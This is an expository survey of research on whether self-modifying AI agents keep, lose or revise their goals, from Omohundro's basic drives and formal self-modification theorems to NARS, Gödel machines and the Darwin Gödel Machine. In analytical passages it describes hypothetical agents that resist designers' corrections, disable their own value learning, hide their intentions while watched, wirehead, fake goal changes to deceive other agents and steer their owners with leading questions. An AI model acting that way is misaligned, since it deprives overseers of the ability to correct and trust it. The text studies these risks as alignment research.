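In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) suggests a way to deal with forced feedback. He argues that people cannot describe their values adequately in rules, so an agent should learn them statistically and then evaluate outcomes at one time by the values people hold at a different time. An agent that had to judge its results by what its user valued before it started work would gain nothing by changing or threatening the user afterwards. But it would still have to learn those values accurately, and it could not easily adjust if the user sincerely changed their mind.

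A trained agent may also come to care about something other than its reward. In the systems Byrnes discusses, the agent judges its plans by a learned estimate of their value. Past rewards shape this estimate, but it can differ from the actual reward for a plan the agent has never tried. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug even though taking it would feel good, and Hibbard uses a similar example to defend model-based utility. Such an agent might refuse a delusion box that Ring and Orseau's ideal reward-seeker would use, but its designers would not have chosen what it cared about instead. Byrnes therefore treats the mismatch between reward and learned value as a second source of danger.

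Sutton and Byrnes exchanged replies on X in April 2025. Silver later left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, a 2026 Wired article, Silver says that developing agents inside simulations will help with safety, because researchers can watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. Such tests could expose a reward that leads to openly harmful behaviour. They would be less informative about the agent Byrnes describes, which would behave well as long as it expected its developers to correct it.

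## Whether a system that can rewrite its goals will keep them

Byrnes's agent hides its intentions so that it can keep its present goal. The best-known argument for expecting this is in Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008), which concludes that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification.

### Omohundro's argument

The argument has four premises:

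1. An agent chooses its actions by how well their predicted results serve its present goal.
2. Its possible actions include changing its goal and preventing others from changing it.
3. After a change, the agent will work towards the new goal.
4. The present goal will usually fare worse if the agent works towards something else.

If these are true, the agent usually has a reason to keep its goal and to stop others from changing it. Keeping the goal is itself a derived goal, so the agent doesn't have to be attached to it. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro imagines an arsonist who gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, which would lead it to destroy the books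 it used to protect.

Omohundro allows for a few exceptions. An agent whose utility is how long its stored utility function equals zero would do best to set that function to zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent might also change its goal to influence other agents, which is a much larger exception.

The paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the argument altogether. An agent is irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. But once a robot has given up the goal of playing chess, it is not failing to pursue any goal it has. The paper concludes that giving up a goal is not in itself irrational. An agent that believed burning books was wrong might have a reason not to become a book-burner, but Omohundro's argument is supposed to work without any moral beliefs.

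One reply is that the robot still has its old goal when it decides whether to change it. If that goal covers next year's games, giving it up now predictably leads to fewer of them. This works only if the robot uses its present goal to judge what happens after the change. A robot whose goal covered only its current move would have no reason to protect that goal. Omohundro's conclusion therefore depends on how an agent values its future as well as on whether it is rational.

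### Three ways to value the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter work this out formally. At each step their agent does something in the world and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. It can choose any function that gives values between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

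$$\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u(h_k)$$

where $t$ is the present step, $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. The total can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. The formula leaves two things open: which utility function $u$ the agent uses to judge later steps, and whether its predictions allow for the way a change would alter its behaviour.

A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent judges future steps by its current utility function, but predicts that modifying itself won't change how it behaves. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts how it will behave after the modification.

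Their main example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility is the reward it receives for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with the constant 1. If it did so, every position would be worth 1 to it, including a lost one.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so the maximum total is 10. The agent expects an average reward of 0.6 per move if it tries to win and 0.1 if it has no reason to choose good moves. The table shows how each kind of agent values the future from the next move onwards.

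| Agent | Function that judges later moves | Play that the agent predicts after the command | Value of keeping the goal | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The constant 1, once installed | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present function | As good as now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present function | Careless | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, and the realistic agent doesn't. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might type the command by chance and then play badly, a result it did not foresee.

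### The three theorems

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent.

For a hedonistic agent, always choosing the utility function that returns a constant 1 is an optimal plan. No plan can score more than 1 at any step, and this one scores 1 at every step whatever happens. After this change, the agent may care only about surviving to enjoy its high scores, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone switches it off. Everitt and colleagues leave open the conditions that would lead to each result.

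An ignorant agent gives the same value to any two plans that differ only in how they modify the agent. This follows because it predicts its later actions from its present program, and neither its utility function nor its expectations about the world depend on the modification. Every term in the sum that gives a plan's value is therefore the same for both plans. As a result, the agent has no reason to either damage itself or avoid doing so.

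According to the theorem, if a realistic agent's first program makes the best possible choices by the original utility function, so will every program it later changes into. Suppose the agent is considering a successor that would choose badly after one particular observation. The model gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so this flaw makes the successor's expected value lower than that of the first program, and an optimal agent will not install it. The same reasoning applies to every later successor. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent can actually reach, so a successor could still play badly in a chess opening that it never uses.

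Hibbard had already proved a similar proposition in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent changes its program only if the change is a strict improvement, so it keeps its current program when another is equally good. He argues by contradiction that no other program can be worth more than the current one, because the current one is assumed to be choosing the best option already. This shows that at least one optimal agent never modifies itself. The theorem for realistic agents covers every optimal agent, however it breaks ties.

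The difference matters because Hibbard's rule would also stop an ignorant agent from modifying itself. The ignorant chess agent values both options at 6, and the rule breaks ties in favor of no change, so the agent would keep its utility function. Hibbard's proposition therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that understands the danger from one that avoids it only because of the tie-breaking rule.

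The theorem allows a realistic agent to change its utility function, provided it still serves its original goal equally well. Everitt and colleagues point out that, for any way of behaving, some utility function assigns that behavior maximum utility. A chess agent could replace "win games" with "make the moves my present program would make" and play exactly as well as before, though it would no longer pursue winning for its own sake.

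This freedom is useful to a self-programming system. Designers could penalise all self-modification to prevent dangerous changes, but this would also discourage harmless improvements such as faster code. Omohundro also expects a capable system to get around such a penalty, perhaps by building another agent to run the modified program. A realistic agent needs no penalty because it already rejects changes that would serve its goal less well.

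### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee applies only to an agent that knows what each modification will do. The chess agent knows that the command will make it play carelessly. Skaba's AGINAO lacks such knowledge because it learns what its programs are good for only by running them. An important next step, according to Everitt and colleagues, is to replace the assumption of such knowledge with an ability to learn the consequences of modifications.

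The agent must also optimise perfectly, which no real system can do in a complicated world.

Finally, the theorem applies only if a modification does not affect what the agent observes. It does not cover the delusion box, so a realistic chess agent might still reprogram the chessboard to report false wins. The model also leaves out changes that someone else makes to the agent.

### Agents that optimise imperfectly

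One might expect a nearly perfect agent to be nearly as safe as a perfect one. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this is not always so. They consider agents whose choices can fall short of the best possible expected value by a small amount $\varepsilon$. If such an agent can modify itself, the value it is losing by step $t$ can be as large as

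$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

This is because discounting shrinks distant losses. A loss of $\delta$ that begins at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{\,t-1}\delta$ at the start. An agent that tolerates errors of up to $\varepsilon$ will therefore tolerate a loss of up to $\varepsilon/\gamma^{\,t-1}$ at step $t$. The other term is the most any agent can lose.

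For example, a chess agent with a discount factor of 0.9 might tolerate errors of 0.01, a thousandth of the maximum total of 10. It could play well for 66 moves and then turn itself into an agent that earns nothing from move 67. Measured at move 67, the loss is up to 10. Measured at the start, it is only $10 \times 0.9^{66}$, or about 0.0096, which is within the tolerance. With the same proportional error, an agent that discounts the future less heavily can't fail completely until later. If its discount factor were 0.99, it could not lose everything before move 689.

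Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong information. One has a utility function that differs from the correct one by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step. Another is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ about the probabilities of what it will observe. The table compares the upper limits on each agent's loss when $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Imperfection | Step 1 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
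|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | 0.01 | 1.03 | 10 |
| Slightly wrong utility function | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The errors are in different units, so the rows can be used to compare how losses change over time, but not which imperfection is worse overall. Only imperfect choices make losses grow through self-modification. Losses from wrong information don't grow, because the agent still rejects every modification that looks harmful by its own nearly correct standard. The same is true of an agent that discounts the future too heavily but otherwise chooses perfectly.

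These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this way. Their model also gives the agent unlimited power to modify itself and assumes that nobody can correct it. The agent might not object to the result, since it has lost almost nothing by its own discounted standard. The loss matters to designers who care about the distant future and used discounting only to make the calculation manageable. Telling the agent about its limitations might not help, because it could make the same error when reasoning about them.

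The result weakens Omohundro's argument for real systems. A self-programming system may have good reason to keep its goal and still lose it by making a change whose bad effects are too distant to influence its decision.

### When other agents react to the goal

A perfect agent may also give up its goal deliberately, if others treat it differently because of what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes several such cases. The agent still judges the change by its old goal, as Omohundro's argument assumes, but it achieves more of that goal by abandoning or diluting it.

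An agent might change its goals to make a promise credible. Suppose an agent that wants only paperclips offers Alice a reward if she treats it well. Good treatment would bring it 10 paperclips, and giving the reward would leave it with 7. Once Alice has treated it well, the agent would do better to keep all 10. Alice foresees this and treats it badly, so it gets nothing. If the agent visibly changes its utility function to include a large penalty for breaking promises, Alice can trust it, and it ends up with 7 paperclips. Intending to keep the promise would not be enough, because Alice is reacting to the goal the agent will have when it decides whether to give the reward.

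Changing its goal can also help an agent bargain. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that has made itself hate receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, unless the other has made the same change. An agent that wants paperclips and expects enemies might make itself hate green ones. Its enemies would then produce green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal.

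These cases don't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because the theorem assumes that an agent's modifications don't affect what it observes, and here they affect Alice's behaviour. Hibbard similarly assumes that the environment cannot read the agent's program. If others can read the program, a realistic agent may change its goal because the change serves its current goal, which is the same reason it would otherwise keep it.

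*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tests for this kind of incentive by capping the value of changing a goal at the value of keeping it, then checking whether the agent's best actions differ. In Alice's case, the cap lowers the value of changing from 7 to 0, the same as the value of keeping the goal. The agent no longer has a reason to change its goal, so the original goal did give it an incentive to tamper with itself.

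Miller and colleagues argue that such a change requires other agents to observe the goal at least partly, perhaps by inspecting the code or inferring the goal from behaviour. An agent would usually do even better by only pretending to change, so others would look for evidence that is hard to fake. It could also make a real change but hide a program that later restored the old goal. The changed agent would want to keep its new goal, so it would have a reason to search itself for that program. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it would have little need to make or fake such a change.

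Omohundro accepts similar exceptions when an agent is poor or under threat. A poor system might take payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up part of its goal to avoid destruction. These exceptions could be common, because most agents depend on others for something.

A series of sensible changes can also end very badly for the original goal. Suppose a paperclip agent and a thumbtack agent form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both products. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. War would leave 50 paperclips and 50 thumbtacks, while agreement would produce 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Agreement is worth 150 under the shared goal and war is worth 50, so both allies agree. But under the first agent's original paperclip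 goal, agreement is worth 0 and war is worth 50.

Miller and colleagues suggest that the agent could protect itself by making its first change conditional, so that it would accept later changes only if they also served its original goal. But its ally might then trust it less, because the agent could serve that goal very well by abandoning thumbtacks as soon as the alliance was no longer useful.

In theory, a self-programming AI would keep almost nothing of its original goals in the most competitive environments. Suppose many agents with the same technology compete for scarce resources, and those that fall slightly behind die. If agents gain resources by giving more weight to goals that attract allies or deter enemies, each must keep increasing that weight to survive. The agents could agree on a limit, but each would be tempted to cheat. Van Hateren predicted that reproduction would push machines'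 goals towards fitness. Here the agents change their own goals, but competition still determines which goals last. This argument depends heavily on the agents failing to cooperate.

### Keeping a mistaken goal

Where none of these exceptions applies, an agent that reliably protects its goal will protect a mistaken goal as reliably as a correct one. Suppose designers want a chess agent that gives beginners enjoyable games, but they reward it only for winning. It beats every beginner in a few moves, so the designers prepare an update that rewards close games. The agent predicts that the update would reduce its wins from 90% to 50%. It judges the update harmful because its current utility function counts only wins, not the beginners' disappointment that led the designers to prepare the update.

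Everitt and colleagues accept that a realistic agent will resist such a correction. How much this matters depends on what the agent can do and how large the mistake is. An agent that can only type chess moves may be unable to stop its designers, while one that can copy itself to other computers has more ways to resist. Tětek and colleagues find that a perfect optimiser with a utility error of 0.01 per step loses at most 2% of the maximum total. With an error of 0.5, the limit on the loss reaches 100%, so it offers no protection.

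An agent that can't foresee how the update will affect its behaviour would have no reason to resist it. But it would also have no reason to avoid damaging itself. Designers who give an agent enough foresight to avoid accidental damage also give it a reason to oppose their corrections, unless its goal already gives those corrections some weight.

A system may also make a mistake when it first writes down its goal. Omohundro expects early systems to have goals that are implicit in their algorithms, and to make these explicit so that future versions can pursue them. A self-programming system might do this by studying its own past behaviour. If the chess agent had mostly played weak opponents, it might conclude that its goal was to beat weak opponents. Once it began using this mistaken goal to make decisions, it would protect it as carefully as the right one.

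The same incentive can stop an agent from learning what to value. Suppose designers give a household robot a utility function that counts cups of tea served, and plan to replace it as the robot learns what its owner likes. The robot predicts it will soon learn that the owner prefers coffee. Its present function gives no value to serving coffee, so the robot has a reason to switch off the learning now. Everitt and colleagues note that this problem arises when value learning (learning goals from experience) works by changing the utility function itself.

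Self-modification can also impair learning about the world. Designers sometimes make an agent try random actions so that it doesn't settle too early on a false picture of its surroundings. These actions usually lower the utility the agent expects under its current beliefs. A realistic agent may therefore remove the exploration from its program and lose the chance to discover that those beliefs were wrong.

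An agent that does not try to resist correction can still lose the ability to learn from it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) builds on the conflict between utility and learning that Wang and colleagues identified. An agent that can change what it represents, how it updates or which changes it accepts may keep performing well in the short term even as later feedback affects it less and less. The household robot might delete the part of its model that recognises annoyance in its owner's voice so that it can plan faster. It would serve tea just as well the next day, but if the owner later complained in an annoyed voice, the robot could not tell from the tone that anything was wrong.

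## Rules by which a system may revise its ultimate goals

The household robot that counted cups of tea had a reason to stop learning, because what it learned would have replaced its utility function. Designers can remove that reason by never giving the robot a single goal to protect. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposes an agent that starts with a pool of possible utility functions, assigns a probability to each, and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in.

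### Learning which goal is the right one

Let $h$ be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let $P(U \mid h)$ be the probability of utility function $U$ after that history. Dewey's agent values the history at

$$V(h) = \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

and chooses the action with the highest expected $V$. The blog post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates the idea with a drone that brings its owner a sandwich and can fly either to the owner's workplace or to the owner's home.

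Suppose the drone assigns a probability of 0.6 to the goal of delivering to work and 0.4 to the goal of delivering to the owner's home. A sandwich delivered to work is worth 1 under the first goal, and a sandwich delivered to the home is worth 0.5 under the second, because the flight is longer and the sandwich arrives cold. A sandwich in the wrong place is worth nothing. If the drone leaves at once, its best choice is to fly to work, which has an expected value of 0.6. If it first asks where the owner is and gets a true answer, the expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so it has a reason to ask. A drone whose only goal was to deliver to work would gain nothing by asking, and might prefer not to hear the answer.

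But the drone might ask a leading question, such as "You're at work, aren't you?" An owner at work always says yes, and a distracted owner at home says yes three times out of four, so the drone hears yes 90% of the time. The value of asking this way depends on the rule that turns answers into probabilities.

| What the drone does | Value if its rule takes answers at face value | Value if its rule allows for the leading question |
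|---|---|---|
| Leaves without asking | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Asks a neutral question | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Asks the leading question | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Under the face-value rule, the drone chooses the leading question because it can then pursue the easier goal more often. Only 70% of its sandwiches then reach the owner, compared with all of them after a neutral question. Under the more careful rule, a yes raises the probability of the work goal only to two thirds, so the leading question gives the drone no advantage.

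In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when agents that learn their values have a motive to steer what they learn, and describes an "indifferent" agent without that motive. Hibbard treats the same problem as one case of inconsistency between an agent's utility function and the definition it comes from.

The drone can change where it delivers, but the formula for $V$ never changes. Suppose the owner says "home" today but has eaten 80% of past lunches at work. A drone whose rule relies on the owner's statement will fly home, while one whose rule relies on past lunches will fly to work, although both have the same pool of goals and the same evidence. Each would also reject the other's rule, because its own $V$ ranks the other's destination lower. The rule that links evidence to goals is therefore the ultimate standard, and an agent with enough foresight will protect it as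 the realistic chess agent protected its utility function.

The designers also choose which candidate goals are in the pool. If the owner is in the park and no goal in the pool mentions parks, ordinary updating can't correct the omission, because a goal that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. Finally, the designers set how large the candidate goals' scores are relative to each other. If they had scored a home delivery at 5 instead of 0.5, a drone that had no way to ask would fly home even though it assigned the work goal a higher probability, because the expected value of flying home would be 0.4 × 5 = 2, compared with 0.6 for flying to work.

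### Goals about how goals may change

Designers who can't list the right candidates might still want to limit how fast a system's goals change. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes to do this with metagoals, which are goals about how goals may change. The system spends most of its effort on its ordinary goals and some on its metagoals.

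Goertzel's first kind of metagoal aims at goals that eventually stay almost the same. Let $G(t)$ be the system's goals at time $t$, and let $d$ be a metric, a measure of how far apart two sets of goals are. The metagoal tells the system to shape its revisions so that, after each period of length $N$,

$$d\big(G(t+N),\,G(t)\big) < c\; d\big(G(t),\,G(t-N)\big)$$

for some fixed $c$ below 1. Each change must be smaller than the one before by at least this factor.

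Suppose a robot's goal is to keep a room at 29 degrees, and it revises this target to 25, then 23, then 22, each time halving the distance to a resting point of 21. The changes are 4, 2 and 1 degrees, so they meet the condition for any $c$ above 0.5. A second robot might start at 53 degrees and revise its target to 49, 47 and 46, on the way to 45. Its changes are the same size, so it also converges, but on a temperature that would make people ill. The condition concerns only the size of the changes, so convergence doesn't show that the resting point is good.

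The condition also doesn't keep a system close to its original goal, because it limits each change only in proportion to the previous one. After a change of size $D$, the later changes can add up to almost $Dc/(1-c)$. If $c$ is 0.9, a robot that has just moved its target by 4 degrees could still move it nearly 36 degrees more.

### What the contraction argument assumes

Goertzel's argument relies on the contraction mapping theorem. A function $F$ is a contraction if applying it to any two points brings them closer together by at least a fixed factor:

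$$d\big(F(x),F(y)\big) \le c\; d(x,y), \qquad c<1$$

A contraction is a function that brings any two points $x$ and $y$ closer together by at least a fixed factor. In a suitable space, it has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly from any starting point leads there. Goertzel takes $x$ and $y$ to be probability distributions over the whole state of the system, including its memory and goals, and argues that the metagoal makes the system's development a contraction on average.

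This step needs more than the metagoal provides, because the theorem compares any two starting points and the metagoal compares a system only with its own past. The two robots above both obey the metagoal, yet their targets start 24 degrees apart and stay that far apart after every revision. A system could therefore settle at a point determined by where it started or by an early accident. Goertzel does list the possibility of several resting points among seven ways the argument could fail. The metagoal might also be too weak compared with the system's other goals, and later self-modifications might work around it. The metric could miss something important, too. If the robot's metric compares only temperatures, a change in whose comfort the robot cares about counts as no change.

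Chance events also keep disturbing the goals. If each revision halves the gap but a chance event then moves the target by up to 1 degree, the gap can stay as large as 2 degrees forever. Goertzel accepts this and expects goals to keep fluctuating slightly instead of becoming fixed. Rare but extreme events could undo the average contraction.

The second kind of metagoal lets goals keep changing at a moderate pace. The system estimates the most that its goals could plausibly vary over a period, and brings this estimate closer to a target rate. If the target rate is 3 degrees a year and the robot's estimate is 11, the gap is 8, and repeatedly halving the gap would give estimates of 7, 5 and 4. The robot would need a good model of itself to make such estimates, and this may take more computation than comparing its present goal with its last one. Changes can also accumulate even at the target rate.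 At 3 degrees a year, the robot could be 30 degrees from its original goal after ten years.

For systems with a lot of computing power, Goertzel bases other versions on Schauder's theorem, which guarantees under certain conditions that a resting point exists. The theorem doesn't guarantee that there is only one or provide a way to find it, so these versions search for an approximate resting point. Goertzel also suggests combining metagoals so that a system lets its goals evolve when this seems manageable and holds them steady when too much is uncertain.

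In the simplest version, the metagoal and the metric stay fixed. In a more flexible version, the metagoal can change too, provided that its own changes keep shrinking. In the most flexible version, the system can also revise the metric, judging each revision by the metric it already has. Goertzel analyses this case using a fixed "super-metric" that the system itself doesn't use, and assumes that changes which shrink by the system's metric also shrink by the super-metric. He describes all the proofs as rough sketches, and offers metagoals as a way to make good behaviour more likely, not to guarantee it.

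### A second utility function

A system can also have one utility function for its work and another for judging changes to the first. *Can Machines Design?* (Hein and Condat, 2018) adds this second kind of function, $u_{\text{meta}}$, to the Gödel machine. The resulting design Gödel machine produces designs, such as one for a car chassis, and scores them with a utility function $u$. It may rewrite its design rules, its sequence of design steps or $u$ itself if it can prove that the change would score higher on $u_{\text{meta}}$.

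By default, $u_{\text{meta}}$ is 1 if the change satisfies the Gödel machine's target theorem and 0 if it doesn't. The machine then evaluates a new $u$ by the old one, as the original Gödel machine does, so $u_{\text{meta}}$ adds nothing.

The second function matters when it measures something different from $u$. Suppose $u$ rewards a light chassis, while $u_{\text{meta}}$ measures how many kilometres the finished cars travel before the chassis fails. If the machine proves that rewarding strength as well as lightness would make the cars last longer, it replaces $u$ with a function that rewards both. Lightness was therefore a derived goal, and durability was the ultimate one. The machine may also rewrite $u_{\text{meta}}$, but it must first prove that the change is an improvement according to the current $u_{\text{meta}}$. Hein and Condat present this as a framework and leave a more formal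 version and a working prototype to future work.

### Derived goals that outlive their parents

Some systems acquire new ultimate goals without deciding to revise the old ones. Thórisson and colleagues identify two kinds of self-programming system in which a derived goal may become logically independent of the goal it came from. The first kind reasons from evidence, and their example is NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System developed by the computer scientist Pei Wang. The second kind is autocatalytic, meaning its parts keep producing and replacing one another as it runs. One such system is AERA, an architecture built by some of the same researchers.

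*Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) defines intelligence as the ability to adapt and to work with insufficient knowledge and resources. NARS has limited storage, must respond in real time and forgets items whose priority falls too low. Its goals are statements that it tries to make true, and it derives new ones by reasoning backwards from its beliefs. Suppose a solar-powered robot running NARS has the goal of being charged, and has learned that standing by the south window charges it. It can then derive the goal of standing there.

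NARS doesn't act on a derived goal at once, since the action might spoil something more important. It first uses the goal to adjust the statement's desire-value, which measures how strongly the evidence supports the claim that the system wants the statement to be true. A desire-value has two parts, in the same form as the system's measure of truth:

$$f = \frac{w^{+}}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+1}$$

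Here $w$ is the total amount of evidence, $w^{+}$ is the amount in favour, $f$ is the frequency and $c$ is the confidence. If nine out of ten pieces of evidence favour standing by the window, $f$ is 0.9 and $c$ is about 0.91. The evidence can come from several goals, since the window may also be a good place to watch for visitors. NARS actively pursues only statements with high desire-values.

From then on, NARS treats the derived goal like any other. It doesn't permanently keep the link to the parent goal, and it may forget the parent goal while the derived one remains. If engineers later install a charging plate in the hall, the robot may keep going to the window for some time. It might spend so long there that its battery runs flat, although it first went there to charge.

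Wang calls this "goal alienation" in *A General Theory of Intelligence* and relates it to what the psychologist Gordon Allport called functional autonomy in 1937. It doesn't happen in an ordinary computer program, because a subroutine stops when the routine that called it no longer needs it.

Wang accepts the drift for several reasons. A system with limited resources can't remember where every goal came from and check the connection each time it acts. It also can't be sure that a derived goal has become useless just because its parent goal is gone, since it may serve other goals or the parent may come back. Wang thinks that allowing only goals that provably serve the original ones would produce a conventional computer that does only what its users literally ask. Wang also values some of the drift's consequences. People probably first made music or played games for some practical purpose,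 and now do so for fun. Many outstanding scientists and athletes enjoy their work for its own sake.

These reasons support allowing some drift, but they don't show that a system has to tolerate all of it. The robot could record where its few strongest goals came from and check occasionally whether the window still charges it. This would take much less work than tracking every goal, and the robot could still keep the habit if it served another purpose. Wang's comparison with people also covers only cases we admire. It leaves out alienated goals like that of a person who started earning money to support a family and now neglects the family to earn more.

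In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), Wang argues that the choice of original goals is less decisive than many writers on AI safety assume, because goals derived from good original goals may still have terrible results. A system will probably derive goals such as acquiring resources, as Omohundro predicted, but its other goals will restrain these. Wang therefore recommends preventing dangerous goals from becoming dominant instead of trying to prevent them from forming. An alienated goal still came from an earlier goal and a belief, so people can influence it through the system's experience as well as its original goals.

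NARS can change any of its goals and beliefs, but it does so according to built-in rules for deriving goals and calculating desire-values. An error in these rules could therefore affect any goal the system has. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) reports that the desire-value calculations in existing versions of NARS "may not have been well justified", and gives a simple example in which they lead to a paradox. The theory also did not specify how the system should reason about events it wants to avoid. The paper proposes treating these as separate "anti-goals" with their own rules.

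AERA's designers give it less freedom to revise its goals. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes how AERA starts from a small amount of hand-written code and builds most of its own programs from experience. A prototype learned to hold a spoken dialogue, including gestures, by watching people do it. The system creates its own lower-level goals, and when resources are scarce it may postpone or drop some of its main ones. But it may not rewrite the part that manages its motivations, because it could then break the constraints its designers imposed.

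### Could a system choose its own ends?

Engineers usually call a system autonomous if it can choose how to reach a goal without human help. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Yamada, 2025) calls this weak autonomy and reserves strong autonomy for systems that set their own goals and values. Philosophers often mean the stronger sense, following Kant's idea of giving oneself the law.

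In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that a machine could be autonomous in this sense. The paper responds to Omohundro and others, who argue that a rational agent can be expected to keep its final goal. Totschnig calls this the finality argument and replies that it treats an agent's goal as separate from its understanding of the world, when the goal depends on that understanding in two ways.

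One is the goal's meaning. A machine told to make as many paper clips as possible would have to decide whether a bent wire is still a paper clip once making them has left no paper and no people. More precise wording would not settle such questions for good, because technical terms depend on theories that may turn out to be wrong. If someone gave us a goal about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, we would have to decide whether to follow what that person meant or what they would have meant had they known modern chemistry. De Blanc treated a similar problem as one of translation. Totschnig thinks that no one can predict how a very capable machine would translate its goal, so for practical purposes the machine would be deciding what its goal is.

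A system could also judge a goal by its validity. According to Totschnig, a machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal is valid only because it serves some higher value, and would adopt only goals that fit the values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or an individual's will. Whichever view is right, Totschnig expects the machine to change its original goal once it finds values in that source.

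Critics can accept Totschnig's account of goals and use it to argue against his conclusion. If a goal gets its force from a higher value, that value must get its force from somewhere too. Either the chain never ends, or some standard has force without anything above it. A defender of the finality argument can say that the machine's original utility function is that standard. This reply seems especially strong if values come from an individual's will, because it is hard to say what a machine's will would be apart from the function that guides its choices. Understanding a value is also different from being moved by it, since a chess program might learn everything about why people value kindness and still use this knowledge only to win.

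Totschnig could answer that the first standard comes from reason itself, not from the designers. A machine that reasons well about facts must give up beliefs that conflict with its evidence, and perhaps it would treat its goals the same way. Goertzel draws on the philosopher John Rawls's related idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their particular judgements until the two support each other. A machine that did this might end up with goals that no designer foresaw. But it would still be using coherence as a standard, and many different sets of goals are coherent, with a machine that cared only about paper clips possibly among the most coherent.

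The view that every choice of ends presupposes a standard therefore still allows a system to change its goals a great deal. It rules out choosing goals without any prior standard, much as the protected-or-open argument did for fitness functions. In Yamada's account of strong autonomy, for example, a self-modification function can rebuild a system's goals and evaluation criteria, such as when the system needs to adapt to new social norms. In that case, fitting the norms is already the standard for the new criteria.

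Dennis (2020), replying to Totschnig in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, rejects the finality argument because no agent has a perfect model of the world. An agent might change its utility function by mistake, or deliberately because it uses a decision method other than maximising expected utility. But Dennis also doubts that a fixed utility function rules out full autonomy. A machine whose highest function was the good of humanity could make paper clips until there were enough and then turn to something more useful. Most people would probably call it autonomous, even though its highest function never changed. Designers might also be able to give a machine permanent values, if they could specify them accurately.

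Segerdahl (2022) raises a different objection to the debate. Its participants warn one another against picturing AI in the wrong human terms, yet they seem to want to project the right human self-image onto it. Segerdahl asks whether that aim makes sense. If it doesn't, the fact that people sometimes reorient their lives is little evidence of what a machine would do.

Whether designers should allow such autonomy is a separate question. Wheeler's *Autonomy* describes the fear that a superintelligent machine would generate goals radically different from ours. Totschnig's argument gives this fear some support. If it is right, we need not worry about a machine that turns everything into paper clips, but we also can't hope to keep a very capable machine under our control. Nivel and colleagues prevent the system from rewriting its motivations, which also preserves any mistakes the designers made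 in them. Goertzel doubts that this restriction would last in a machine at or above the human level, because the machine could work around the protected part or persuade someone to change it.

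## Test scores as fitness in language-model agents that rewrite themselves

Designers, not the agents, set the ultimate goals of most language-model agents that rewrite themselves. They give the agent a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, and use the score as the global fitness function. A coding agent can complete such a test in hours, which avoids Skaba's three-year trials, and the designers don't have to define general intelligence. But the score is a proxy for what the designers want, so the approach depends on how closely the two match.

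### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the original Gödel machine's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced its proofs with tests. They began with one coding agent, a language model with a short Python program around it. The program gave the model instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model never changed, so all the improvement had to come from changes to the program.

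In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent reviews its own test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however low its score.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but it never reaches zero. Keeping low-scoring agents eligible helped in the main experiment, because the line that led to the eventual winner included two agents, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents. A system that always built on the best agent so far would have abandoned that line.

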